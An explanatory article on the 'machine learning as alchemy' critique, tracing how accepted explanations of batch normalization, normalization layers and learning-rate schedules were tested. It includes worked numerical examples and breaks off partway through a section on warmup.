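# Folklore and pretrained models in place of understanding in machine learning, and the effect on newcomers

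## What is the claim, and who made it?

In machine learning, programs acquire their behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. The dominant method, deep learning, uses neural networks with many layers. It works very well, but nobody can fully explain why. In 2017 and 2018, Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, and Benjamin Recht, of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that the field's practical success had outpaced researchers' understanding of their own techniques. Rahimi also criticised how newcomers were taught, writing that they were given "little more than folklore and pre-trained deep nets" and then asked to innovate.

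In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect such a theory to emerge, but they report that people still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little role in daily practice.

### How people train a neural network

A neural network is a long formula that turns input numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph, into output numbers, such as a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". The numbers pass through a series of layers, whose arrangement is called the architecture. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, adds up the results, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns every negative value into zero. The largest networks have hundreds of billions of parameters.

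Training means finding good values for the parameters. It needs a dataset of examples and a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the wanted ones. The parameters usually start at random values. Gradient descent then calculates the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter, and moves each parameter a little way downhill:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

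The computer repeats this step thousands or millions of times. Backpropagation computes the gradient layer by layer, though people often use the word loosely to mean all of gradient descent.

The learning rate sets the size of each step. It is a hyperparameter, a setting chosen by a person or a search procedure rather than learned during training. Other hyperparameters include the number of layers, their width, and the number of examples in each step. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Adam, a popular one, adjusts the step size separately for every parameter. The hyperparameters and the choice of optimizer together make up a recipe. Testing a recipe may take a whole training run, so people have a strong reason to copy one from an earlier project.

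They can also copy a trained model. A laboratory trains a network on a large general dataset (pretraining) and releases the parameters. Someone with a narrower task, such as sorting medical images, starts from that pretrained model and trains it further on a smaller dataset (fine-tuning), usually with a lower learning rate.

Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value at every step, which few other sciences allow. Networks are still hard to explain because millions of parameters change together, and the outcome depends in subtle ways on the hyperparameters and on data that nobody knows how to characterize simply.

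### The 2017 talk

The complaint first drew wide attention at an awards ceremony in 2017. NeurIPS (then called NIPS), the field's main conference, gave its "test of time" award to Rahimi and Recht for a 2007 paper on random features, a way to scale up kernel machines with less computation. Kernel machines are an older family of learning methods with a more settled mathematical theory. According to Synced (2017), 8,000 people attended the conference, and Rahimi told them that "machine learning has become alchemy". He argued that researchers do not know why some algorithms work and others fail, and have no rigorous criteria for choosing one architecture over another. The audience applauded for 40 seconds, according to *AI researchers allege that machine learning is alchemy* (2018), a news report in *Science*. Yann LeCun of Facebook, a pioneer of deep learning, replied that the comparison was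 insulting and wrong.

Many listeners took the talk as a call for more mathematics. About a week later, Rahimi and Recht corrected that interpretation in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). They used "rigor" to mean chiefly "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They complained that experiment in machine learning had come to mean beating benchmarks or trying things until something worked. They wanted experiments like those in physics, which hold most of a system fixed and vary one part to explain a puzzling behaviour. They thought researchers should use "because it worked" as a justification only as a last resort.

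The addendum also softened the word "alchemy". Rahimi and Recht said they had used it, without contempt, to describe a way of working that produces practical results, and that they did not want the field to invent less. Rahimi had panicked on stage and skipped a sentence admiring batch normalization, a widely used type of layer that the talk used as an example of something poorly understood.

### Gradient descent on a two-layer network

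The talk's main technical example was a network simple enough to analyse by hand. It has two layers and no nonlinear functions, so its output is y = W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are tables (matrices) of weights. Multiplying two matrices gives a third, so the network can compute only what a single matrix could. The target is also a single matrix, and a perfect solution exists, so gradient descent only has to find it.

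The target, however, is badly conditioned, meaning that it stretches inputs far more in some directions than in others. The condition number is the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest, and in the talk it was 10²⁰. Gradient descent makes rapid progress on such a problem at first and then becomes very slow, even though it hasn't reached a local minimum (a point where every small step increases the loss).

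The reason is easiest to see on a loss shaped like a bowl, which Gabriel Goh analyses in *Why Momentum Really Works* (2017). Suppose the bowl is steep in one direction and shallow in another. Along each direction, one step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error by

1 − learning rate × curvature

where the curvature measures how sharply the bowl bends that way. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so the learning rate times the curvature must stay between 0 and 2. Above 2 every step overshoots the bottom by more than the last, and training blows up. The steepest direction therefore limits the learning rate for all the others. Researchers call that largest curvature the sharpness.

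Goh's illustration has three directions, with curvatures of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The calculation below assumes a learning rate of 1 and equal initial errors.

| Curvature | Factor applied to the error at each step | Error left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.003% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 37% |

The first step removes about 92% of the loss, because the steep direction contributes most of it. After 100 steps, about 0.1% of the loss is left. A person watching the loss curve would probably think training was finished, but more than a third of the error in the shallow direction remains, and reducing it to 1% takes about 460 steps. The condition number in this example is only 100. At 100,000, it takes about 100,000 steps to remove the first two-thirds of the error in the shallowest direction.

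A two-layer network does not have a bowl-shaped loss, since the weights of one layer multiply those of the other. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, solved that case exactly, under simplifying assumptions that include uncorrelated inputs and a small learning rate. They split the target into modes. A mode pairs one direction in the input with one direction in the output, and has a strength s, the amount of stretch. The network represents each mode by a product ab, with a in the first layer and b in the second, and training has to bring ab up to s. The push on a is proportional to b(s − ab), and the push on b to a(s − ab). When both start close to zero, each holds the other back. The mode stays flat for a long time, rises steeply and then levels off. The time this takes is roughly

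t = (1 / (learning rate × s)) × ln(s/ε)

where ε is the small value from which ab starts, and also the margin by which it may still miss s at the end.

Weak modes are therefore slow to learn. With a learning rate of 0.1 and ε of one millionth, a mode of strength 1 needs about 140 steps, one of strength 0.01 about 9,200, and one of strength 0.00001 more than two million. Raising the learning rate helps only until the strongest mode becomes unstable. The second layer is the reason a badly conditioned target makes training slow. In a single-layer network with the same inputs, the error in every mode would shrink by the same factor at each step, whatever the mode's strength.

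Saxe and colleagues also note, drawing on earlier work, that the loss of this network has no local minima apart from the global one. It does have saddle points, where the slope is zero but the loss can still decrease in some direction. So it would be wrong to explain the flat stretch by saying that training had got stuck in a poor local minimum.

Saxe and colleagues published this solution four years before the 2017 talk, so the slowdown was already understood, at least in linear networks. This limits what the example can prove. It does show that a standard method can do badly on a trivial problem, and that the failure is easy to misread from the loss curve alone. It doesn't show whether large nonlinear networks slow down for the same reason. Saxe and colleagues found similar learning curves in a small nonlinear network, but warned that the resemblance probably depends on the task.

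In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Recht also wrote that practitioners adjust an architecture until gradient descent or Adam can fit it. The architectures that survive are the ones that suit these optimizers, so a faster optimizer that reaches a lower training error may do worse on new data. If that is right, model design and the choice of optimizer are not separate decisions, and an engineer who replaces one part of a working recipe may break it without making any mistake that a textbook would list.

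### What the authors corrected

Colleagues found two faults in the talk's evidence, and the addendum reports both.

One colleague thought a condition number of 10²⁰ seemed high, and it is, because computers store numbers to a limited precision. *Numerical accuracy* (2026), a manual page for the popular deep learning library PyTorch, puts that precision at about 7 decimal digits in single precision and 16 in double precision. When a computer adds two quantities that differ by a factor of 10²⁰, the smaller one is lost, so a sceptic could have blamed the poor result on the arithmetic. Rahimi and Recht lowered the condition number to 10⁵, which is within the limits of either format, and released the code. They saw similar behaviour, so the example still holds.

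The other fault concerned numerical instability, for which the talk had offered three cases. In one, a change in how a program rounded numbers had upset training, but the cause was a bug. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradients, and a setting called β₂ determines how much of the old average survives each step. At the usual value of 0.999, the newest squared gradient has a weight of 0.001. The new rounding procedure turned 0.999 into 1, so new gradients had no weight and the average stayed at its starting value of zero. The formula Adam uses to correct for that starting value then divided by zero. Any program would fail with this setting, so the failure is not evidence against gradient descent, and Rahimi and Recht withdrew the case.

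They stood by the other two cases, in which merely adding the gradients in a different order led training to a very different solution. The mechanism is at least plausible. In double precision, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ comes to 0 when the computer works from left to right, and to 1 when it does the subtraction first. A gradient is a sum over many examples, so the order affects its last digits. Two bug reports cannot establish how often such a small difference grows into a large one in ordinary training.

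### The optics essay

In January 2018 Rahimi wrote an essay asking whether deep learning was mature enough to teach in high schools. It was prompted by an email from a product manager at a very large company, whose engineers were afraid to change a neural network they had to work with. Rahimi spent days trying to find a constructive answer, and was tempted to reply that perhaps the engineers should be scared. An engineer who has to make a given network work on new data will presume that each layer is there for a reason, but the field had no common language for stating those reasons.

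Rahimi contrasted machine learning with lens design. An optical engineer starts with a standard stack of lenses, often named after its inventor, and simulates it to see where it falls short. The engineer then adds elements, lets a numerical optimizer tune their shapes and positions, and simulates again. Like people in machine learning, optical engineers copy recipes and leave the fine adjustment to a computer, but they know what each element does to the light passing through it. In the camera lens that Rahimi showed, each of the 36 elements was there to correct an aberration, a specific flaw in the image such as coloured fringes. American universities train hundreds of such engineers every year, and they are not afraid of their work.

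Rahimi attributed this to the way teachers of optics have organized its theories into a stack, not to optics being easy. Ray optics, at the top, treats light as lines that bend and bounce. It simplifies wave optics, which is an approximate solution of Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, which in turn follow from quantum physics. Each level comes from the one below by a simplifying assumption. A student can start at the top with simple tools and go down a level when those tools fail.

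The stack is fairly recent. Until about a hundred years ago, some of these theories conflicted with each other, and practitioners relied on folklore about light. Galileo built a good telescope, which Rahimi says magnified ten times, nearly a century before Newton formalized ray optics. But Galileo didn't understand light well enough to remove the coloured fringes or widen the field of view. LeCun had already cited the telescope as a case where invention rightly came before theory, and Rahimi used it to show the limits of invention without theory.

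The early theories of light were also false in places. Newton thought light was a spray of particles, while Huygens and Maxwell thought it traveled through an invisible medium called ether. Rahimi called these models silly but valued them because an engineer could put numbers in and get predictions out. The rationale he found lacking in deep learning is a stated reason why a method works, one that makes predictions and could turn out false. It may simplify a great deal. One example is the rule that the learning rate times the curvature must stay below 2.

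Rahimi then spent a Saturday afternoon trying to do for deep learning what others had done for optics over 300 years. The essay lists six phenomena that need explaining. One is the claim that shallow minima of the loss lead to better performance on new data than sharp ones. Another is the finding that networks can memorize randomly assigned labels, yet do well on unseen examples when given real labels. Researchers disagreed about whether some of the phenomena were real, and Rahimi thought the claim about shallow minima could not be true. The available explanations did not fit together into levels, and Rahimi suspected that some of them were false.

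The comparison has a weak point. One reader, in a MetaFilter discussion titled *I wanted to reply that maybe her engineers should be scared* (2018), objected that a lens element does a simple, local job, whereas a unit inside a network is more like a small patch of a hologram. Training adjusts all the units together for the whole task, so there may be no short description of what any one unit contributes. If so, researchers may never develop a vocabulary for what each layer does. Other kinds of explanation would still be possible. For example, the learning-time formula for two-layer networks describes the whole course of training without describing what any single unit does.

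### Four claims in one

Rahimi's Google colleague François Chollet also used the word "folklore", telling the journalist Matthew Hutson that researchers rely on "folklore and magic spells" (excerpted in Willison, 2018). Folklore here means advice about building or training models that circulates without a tested explanation of why it works. Such advice may well be correct, but its users cannot tell when it will stop being correct.

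Tacit skill is different from folklore. An experienced engineer may glance at a loss curve, sense that the learning rate is too high, and be right nine times out of ten without being able to explain how. This ability improves with practice and leaves the company when the engineer does. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi professed the deepest respect for people who have it. An engineer's habit becomes folklore when people pass it on as an instruction ("use 0.001") without the judgement behind it. A tested rule of thumb differs from both because someone has measured where it holds and where it fails. A beginner can use it safely within those limits, even if it lacks a full explanation.

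Hutson (2018), in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, distinguishes the alchemy problem from the reproducibility problem, in which researchers cannot replicate one another's results, and from the "black box" problem of explaining how a particular system reached a particular conclusion. A laboratory could replicate a result without knowing why the method works.

These distinctions divide Rahimi's sentence about newcomers and the argument around it into four claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others.

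1. **People use training methods without a rationale.** One can test this method by method: find the accepted explanation, derive what it predicts, and run the experiment. A single well-explained method would not refute the claim, which concerns common practice.

2. **Recipes and pretrained networks fill the gap.** This is a claim about where settings and models come from. Copying alone is no sign of trouble, as lens designers show. It becomes one if inherited settings turn out to be poor when somebody checks them, or if a pretrained model has properties that its users do not know about.

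3. **Working this way harms innovation.** Rahimi and Recht never said that progress had slowed, and the addendum speaks of amazing recent advances. Their claim was that shared explanations would make more people productive. That compares the field with a version of itself that does not exist, so the evidence for it can only be indirect.

4. **Newcomers are poorly equipped.** In the essay this rests on one manager's email and on Rahimi's own impression of the field. Both are believable, and neither says how common the problem is. A proper test would look at what courses and employers teach, and at what people can do afterwards. It would also have to compare newcomers with experts, since an explanation that nobody has is missing for both, and experts may simply be better at managing without it.

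## What happened when the accepted explanation of a standard method was tested?

Batch normalization, one of Rahimi's examples in the 2017 talk, is a good test case for the claim that people use training methods without a rationale, because its inventors published an explanation with it. Researchers tested that explanation within a year of the talk.

### What batch normalization does

Networks usually train on small groups of examples called batches. A batch normalization layer takes the values that one unit of the network produces for all the examples in a batch, and calculates their mean μ and standard deviation σ. It then replaces each value x by

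y = γ × (x − μ) / σ + β

where γ and β are parameters that the network learns along with its weights.

Suppose a unit produces 3, 9, 11 and 17 for a batch of four examples. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 5, so the normalized values are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. Multiplying by γ = 2 and adding β = 1 gives the next layer −1.8, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.8. With γ = 5 and β = 10, it would receive the original numbers, so normalization does not restrict what the network can compute.

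The output for one example depends on the other examples in the batch. That would be awkward in use, so the network then uses averages of μ and σ collected during training.

### The 2015 explanation

*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced the method and attributed its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", the change in the distribution of a layer's inputs during training as the layers before it change. The layer must then keep readjusting to new inputs while it learns its own task. The problem looked worst for networks that use the sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The sigmoid is almost flat far from zero, so if a layer's inputs drift there, the gradient nearly vanishes and learning stalls. Fixing the mean and variance of each layer's inputs should prevent this.

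The evidence that the method worked was strong. Ioffe and Szegedy added it to Inception, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories.

| Version of the network | Initial learning rate | Steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0015 | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalization | 0.0015 | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| With batch normalization and other changes | 0.0075 | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
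| With batch normalization and other changes | 0.045 | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

Batch normalization alone cut the number of training steps by more than half. The 14-fold speedup in the paper's abstract also required a higher learning rate and several other changes to training, such as a faster decay of the learning rate and more thorough shuffling of the examples. The original network could not use the higher rate of 0.0075 because its parameters grew without limit.

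The evidence for the explanation was much weaker. Ioffe and Szegedy trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, and plotted the inputs to one typical unit during training. With batch normalization, the inputs were more stable and the accuracy was higher. But the stability may not have caused the higher accuracy, and Ioffe and Szegedy ran no experiment that varied the shift while keeping the normalization.

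In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt used Ioffe and Szegedy's batch normalization paper as an example of speculation presented as explanation. They argued that its discussion of internal covariate shift reads like a statement of technical facts, but that its key terms are too imprecise to be true or false. Saying that a distribution changes less requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and Ioffe and Szegedy never named one. The choice of measure matters because a distribution can keep the same mean and variance while its shape changes. Other researchers nevertheless repeated the explanation as fact, and one group called it "well known" in the same year it was published. Lipton and Steinhardt also listed two of Steinhardt's own papers as having the same fault. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) likewise notes that such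 a vague idea is hard to falsify.

### Adding the shift back

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues made the idea precise enough to test. They cited the 2017 talk as raising the same problem and thanked Rahimi and Recht for comments on a draft.

Their main test network was VGG, a fairly simple image classifier. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, for 15,000 steps with 128 examples per batch. It reached a test accuracy of 83% with batch normalization and 80% without it, but the distributions of the layer inputs looked about equally stable in both versions.

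The researchers then deliberately put the instability back. After each batch normalization layer, they multiplied every value by a random factor and added a random shift. At every training step, they drew a new typical factor for each unit, between 1 and 1.25, and a new typical shift, between −0.5 and 0.5. Both also varied somewhat between training examples. In the example above, a factor of 1.2 and a shift of 0.4 would turn the normalized values into −1.28, 0.16, 0.64 and 2.08. At the next step, a factor of 1.1 and a shift of −0.3 would turn the same values into −1.84, −0.52, −0.08 and 1.24. The next layer would therefore receive a different distribution at each step, which batch normalization was supposed to prevent.

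The noisy network trained nearly as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization and much better than the one without batch normalization, although its layer inputs were less stable than those of either network. So batch normalization does not need to keep the means and variances of layer inputs stable to help.

Instability can still harm training. When Santurkar and colleagues added the same amount of noise to the network without batch normalization, it failed to train at all. Normalized networks may tolerate the noise because the next normalization layer removes much of it. If so, batch normalization protects a network from shifts without preventing them, which still differs from the 2015 paper's explanation.

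### Measuring the shift

Because the mean and variance may be the wrong things to measure, Santurkar and colleagues also tried a second definition of internal covariate shift, closer to the idea of a layer that has to readjust. They calculated a layer's gradient on a batch, updated all the earlier layers, and calculated the gradient again on the same batch. They defined the internal covariate shift as the length of the difference between the two gradients. If it is zero, the changes in the earlier layers have not affected how this layer should be updated next.

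By this measure, the networks with batch normalization often had more shift than those without. The difference was largest in a network of 25 layers with no nonlinear functions. The two gradients were nearly identical throughout training when this network had no batch normalization. Adding it made them almost uncorrelated, yet the network trained far better.

### A smoother loss

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization works by making the loss smoother. Sharp curvature limits the learning rate, as in the bowl-shaped example. On a smoother loss, the gradient changes less over a large step, so a higher learning rate is safe.

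To test this, they stopped at points during training, moved various distances along the gradient, and recorded how the loss and the gradient changed. In VGG without batch normalization, the loss varied widely, especially early in training, and the gradient changed nearly 100 times as much as in the normalized network.

Santurkar and colleagues supported their measurements with a proof about a single layer. It bounds the gradient of the loss with respect to one unit's values across the batch. With batch normalization, the gradient's squared length is at most γ²/σ² times what it would be without, minus two terms that cannot be negative. These terms are subtracted because adding the same amount to all the values in a batch, or stretching them about their mean, makes no difference after normalization, so the gradient has no component in those directions. With γ = 2, the factor γ²/σ² is 0.16 if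 σ = 5, but 16 if σ = 0.5, and then the guarantee may be useless. The researchers observed, however, that σ tends to be large in practice.

They also replaced the standard deviation with other measures of size, such as the average absolute value. These variants trained about as well as batch normalization and smoothed the loss to a similar degree, even though they shifted the layer inputs more than no normalization at all. The inventors of batch normalization had meant to control the distributions of layer inputs, and had perhaps found one of several ways to smooth the loss. Santurkar and colleagues concluded that its benefit "might be somewhat serendipitous".

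### Objections to both accounts

Huang and Yu (2020), in *An Internal Covariate Shift Bounding Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, defended a role for covariate shift. They argued that the noise experiment shows only that batch normalization has benefits besides reducing the shift. They also objected to measuring shift by gradients, which are sensitive and need many examples to estimate accurately. Both points are fair, but in making the first, Huang and Yu give up the claim that reducing the shift is the main reason the method works.

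Their own measure was the earth mover's distance, the least average distance one has to move the points of one distribution to turn it into another. They proved that batch normalization puts an upper limit on this distance but does not reduce it. With perfectly estimated means and variances, the limit for a layer of d units is 2d + 2. For 100 units that is 202, so the distribution can still shift a lot. They then designed a layer with a tighter limit, and it beat batch normalization on three image datasets. This is encouraging for their theory, but a method can work even if its inventors are wrong about the reason. Batch normalization was also successful, and it was built on a theory of covariate shift.

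Work in 2019 also cast doubt on the smoothness account. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) points out that a proof about each layer separately implies nothing directly about the smoothness of the whole network. In *PyHessian* (2019), Yao, Gholami and colleagues measured the curvature of whole ResNets, networks in which shortcuts add the input of a block of layers to its output. Removing batch normalization made the loss sharper in ResNets with 32 or 38 layers, as the account predicts, but smoother in a ResNet with 20 layers. Santurkar and colleagues had avoided ResNets because the shortcuts seem to bring some of the same benefits as batch normalization. The new measurements therefore do not contradict the results for VGG, but they show that batch normalization does not smooth the loss in every network.

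*Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) summarizes another explanation, specific to ResNets. Batch normalization reduces the contribution of most blocks at the start of training, so signals mainly follow the shortcuts and the network behaves like a shallower one. This explanation cannot be complete, because batch normalization also helps VGG, which has no shortcuts.

Some teaching material still gives the 2015 explanation. *End-to-End Deep Learning in Wireless Communication Systems* (2026) and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) present internal covariate shift as the problem that normalization addresses. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) does the same, but adds in a footnote that the reason for the method's success is still debated. The older *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that the original explanation seems invalid, but adds that the idea deserves no more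 criticism than the thousands of similarly vague claims that researchers publish every year.

### Three grades of knowledge

Ioffe and Szegedy's table showed that batch normalization works for Inception, and thousands of later projects confirmed that it works elsewhere, so the dispute was never about this. It is harder to know which part of a method makes it work. Experiments that replaced the standard deviation with other measures of size showed that it is not essential. It is harder still to understand the mechanism well enough to predict when the method will fail.

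An engineer can work out some of batch normalization's failures from the formula alone, without knowing why the method helps in large batches. In a batch of one example, x always equals μ, so the output is always β and carries no information about the input. In small batches, the mean and variance are noisy, and batch normalization does worse.

Ioffe and Szegedy also showed from the formula that doubling the weights feeding a normalized unit leaves its output unchanged, because μ and σ double as well, but halves the gradient for those weights. Relative to the size of the weights, the next step is a quarter as large. When a high learning rate inflates the weights, later steps therefore change them proportionally less, which helps explain why normalized networks tolerate high learning rates.

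Peng, Yu and Yu (2024), in *Re-Thinking the Effectiveness of Batch Normalization and Beyond*, came closest to predicting failures that are not obvious from the formula. They proved that a smoother loss, smaller gradients on average, and less variation in the gradient from batch to batch all speed up training. Ordinary batch normalization produces all three effects only with ReLU, the function that turns negative values into zero, so the theory predicts worse training with other nonlinear functions. Based on this theory, they changed the structure and position of the normalization layer, and accuracy rose by more than 15% on average for networks with sigmoids. Ioffe and Szegedy had trained a version of Inception with sigmoids to 69.8% accuracy, while the same network without batch normalization did no better than chance. Ordinary batch normalization can therefore help a sigmoid network a great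 deal and still leave much room for improvement.

### Normalization in transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, mostly use methods related to batch normalization. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) by a list of numbers. Layer normalization calculates the mean and standard deviation over that list, so it needs no other examples. RMSNorm, which many language models use, does not subtract the mean, and it divides by the root mean square instead of the standard deviation. For the list 3, 9, 11 and 17, layer normalization gives −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4, as before, while RMSNorm gives about 0.27, 0.80, 0.98 and 1.52.

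Many researchers believed that deep networks needed some such layer. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, showed that transformers do not. The group included LeCun, who had rejected the comparison with alchemy in 2017. They plotted the outputs of layer normalization against its inputs in trained networks, and in the deeper layers they found an S-shaped curve. About 99% of the values lay on the nearly straight middle part, and the layer squashed the few extreme ones. The researchers guessed that the squashing was what mattered, and replaced each normalization layer with

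y = γ × tanh(αx) + β

where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, and α is a learned number. They called this Dynamic Tanh, or DyT. It calculates no means or variances.

The researchers replaced normalization with tanh(αx) in versions of Meta's language model LLaMA with 7 to 70 billion parameters, training each on 200 billion tokens. At all four sizes, the average score on 15 tasks matched RMSNorm's to three decimal places, and the training loss differed by at most 0.01. A mid-sized image classifier scored 82.5% with tanh(αx) and 82.3% with layer normalization. When the researchers removed tanh and kept only αx, training broke down after the classifier reached 61.0% accuracy. When they kept tanh and removed α, its accuracy fell to 81.1%.

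These ablations are good evidence about which part of DyT makes it effective, but they do not show that normalization is irrelevant. During training, α closely followed one divided by the standard deviation of the layer's inputs, so the network had learned a rough version of the scaling that the designers removed.

The squashing hypothesis also didn't predict where DyT would fail. In preliminary experiments, DyT worked poorly as a replacement for batch normalization in ResNets. Language models also needed a carefully chosen starting value for α. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the best values were 0.8 in the attention blocks (the parts that combine information from different tokens) and 0.2 elsewhere. For the largest model, they were 0.2 and 0.05. Zhu and colleagues found that the width of the network largely determines the best value, but they could only hypothesize about the reason,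 so anyone who copies these values does so without an established explanation for them.

Later papers have proposed alternatives to DyT. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives a similar function that handles extreme values more as layer normalization does. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports a large-scale search for better functions. The best one found, Derf, is also an S-shaped curve, and it outperformed layer normalization, RMSNorm and DyT on tasks involving images, speech and DNA. Most of the gain seems to come from better performance on new data, not a closer fit to the training data. Neither the covariate-shift account nor the smoothness account would have predicted this, because both mainly explain faster training.

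RMSNorm leaves out the mean subtraction used in earlier normalization methods, and designers removed it without fully knowing its effects. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), nonlinear functions whose outputs are positive on average push a network's weights steadily towards negative values. Subtracting the mean suppresses this drift, although Ioffe and Szegedy introduced the subtraction in 2015 for a different reason. Models that use RMSNorm no longer have this safeguard. The drift is not necessarily harmful, but designers could not have foreseen it from the 2015 explanation.

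## Why does changing the learning rate during training help?

According to Hutson, François Chollet used the learning rate as his example of folklore in 2018, complaining that people adopt pet methods for tuning it without understanding why one is better than another. Almost everyone who trains a large network changes the learning rate during the run, usually raising it at the start and lowering it towards the end. The common schedules were introduced with very little explanation, unlike batch normalization, which came with an explanation that later failed a test. Most of the theory about learning-rate schedules dates from 2023 or later.

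### The common schedules

Nearly every schedule begins with warmup. Over the first W steps, the learning rate rises in a straight line from zero to its peak:

learning rate at step t = peak × t / W

Liu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence*, trace warmup back to at least 2016, when the inventors of ResNets used a small constant rate for the first stage of training. Priya Goyal and colleagues introduced the linear increase in 2017. They wanted to train on larger batches with proportionally higher learning rates, but training became unstable unless the rate rose gradually.

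After warmup, the schedules differ. In the table, T is the total number of steps and T₀ is the step when a final decay begins. The percentages of the peak rate assume W = 1,000, T₀ = 80,000 and T = 100,000.

| Schedule | Learning rate after warmup | Step 50,000 | Step 90,000 | Step 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse square root | peak × √(W/t) | 14% | 11% | 10% |
| Cosine | peak × ½ × (1 + cos(π(t − W)/(T − W))) | 51% | 2.5% | 0% |
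| Warmup-stable-decay (WSD) | peak until T₀, then peak × (T − t)/(T − T₀) | 100% | 50% | 0% |

The inverse square root schedule comes from the 2017 paper that introduced transformers. Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter proposed the cosine schedule at about the same time, and it became the default for large models. Researchers working on images had used schedules like WSD by 2022, and Shengding Hu and colleagues popularized it for language models in 2024.

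Every value on the cosine curve depends on T, so a team must decide in advance how long to train. If the team later wants to continue, the rate has already fallen. WSD avoids this problem, as *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) explains for a family of Japanese language models. The developers kept the main run at a constant rate. Whenever they needed a finished model, they copied the run and lowered the rate only in the copy. They had first compared the schedules on a smaller stand-in model, where WSD with a 20,000-step decay in a run of about 100,000 steps gave a lower final loss than cosine.

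*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls WSD the new standard for large-scale pretraining, though it also lists cosine as standard. Some projects use both. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) uses WSD for all pretraining runs and 20 steps of warmup followed by a cosine curve for all fine-tuning runs.

People agree much less about the settings. The WSD baseline in *SOLAR* (2026) spends 10% of training on warmup and 10% on decay, and its learning rate ends at a tenth of the peak. The baseline in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) spends 1% on warmup and 20% on decay. The LLM-jp developers used 2,000 warmup steps, and the *Hitchhiker's Guide* gives 1–5% of training as typical. Any reasons a paper gives tend to be brief. According to *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), warmup reduces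 instability from large gradients at the start, and decay promotes convergence. Both reasons may be right, but they don't help anyone choose between a 1% and a 10% warmup.

### A noisy quadratic

A loss with a single parameter is enough to show why lowering the rate helps. Let x be the distance from the minimum, and let the loss be ½hx², where h is the curvature. The gradient is hx, but a batch of examples gives only an estimate of it, with random noise of variance s. One step at learning rate r then gives

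new x = (1 − rh) × old x − r × noise

As in Goh's bowl, the steps diverge when r exceeds 2/h. Below that limit, x never quite settles at zero, because each step adds fresh noise. The step multiplies the variance of x by (1 − rh)² and adds r²s to it. These two effects balance when the variance V satisfies V = (1 − rh)²V + r²s, which gives V = rs/(h(2 − rh)). The expected loss is ½hV, so it settles at

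rs / (2(2 − rh))

With h = s = 1, this noise floor is about 0.026 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.0025 at 0.01. At 1.9, where training is still stable, it is 9.5.

The lower rate has the lower floor but takes much longer to reach it. Suppose training starts at x = 10, where the loss is 50, and lasts 100 steps.

| Learning rate | Expected loss after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.01 throughout | 6.7 |
| 0.1 throughout | 0.026 |
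| 0.1 for 50 steps, then 0.01 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 for 50 steps, then a straight line down to zero | 0.010 |

A high learning rate moves the weights toward a minimum quickly, and lowering it later reduces the noise in their updates. The loss is flat during the second half of the run at 0.1 and falls as soon as the rate is lowered. People who train language models with a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule also see the loss stay fairly high during the constant phase and drop sharply when the decay begins.

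In a network, lowering the rate early in response to the flat stretch would usually be a mistake. The shallow directions, as in Goh's bowl, are still improving long after the steep ones have reached their noise floor. Cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the loss immediately but makes progress in the shallow directions ten times slower.

The example is much simpler than real training because its curvature never changes, its noise has the same variance everywhere, and it uses plain gradient descent instead of Adam. It also gives no reason for warmup. The best possible schedule here starts at a learning rate of 0.99, falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, and ends with a loss of 0.005. Raising the rate slowly from zero would only waste steps, so any reason for warmup must come from something the example lacks.

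### Rival explanations of warmup

Many people attribute the need for warmup to Adam. Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. At the first step, both averages come from a single batch, so the ratio is almost 1 or −1, and every parameter moves by the full learning rate in a direction set by one noisy gradient. Liyuan Liu and colleagues argued in 2019 that Adam's step sizes vary too much while the averages cover so few batches, and that warmup limits the damage.

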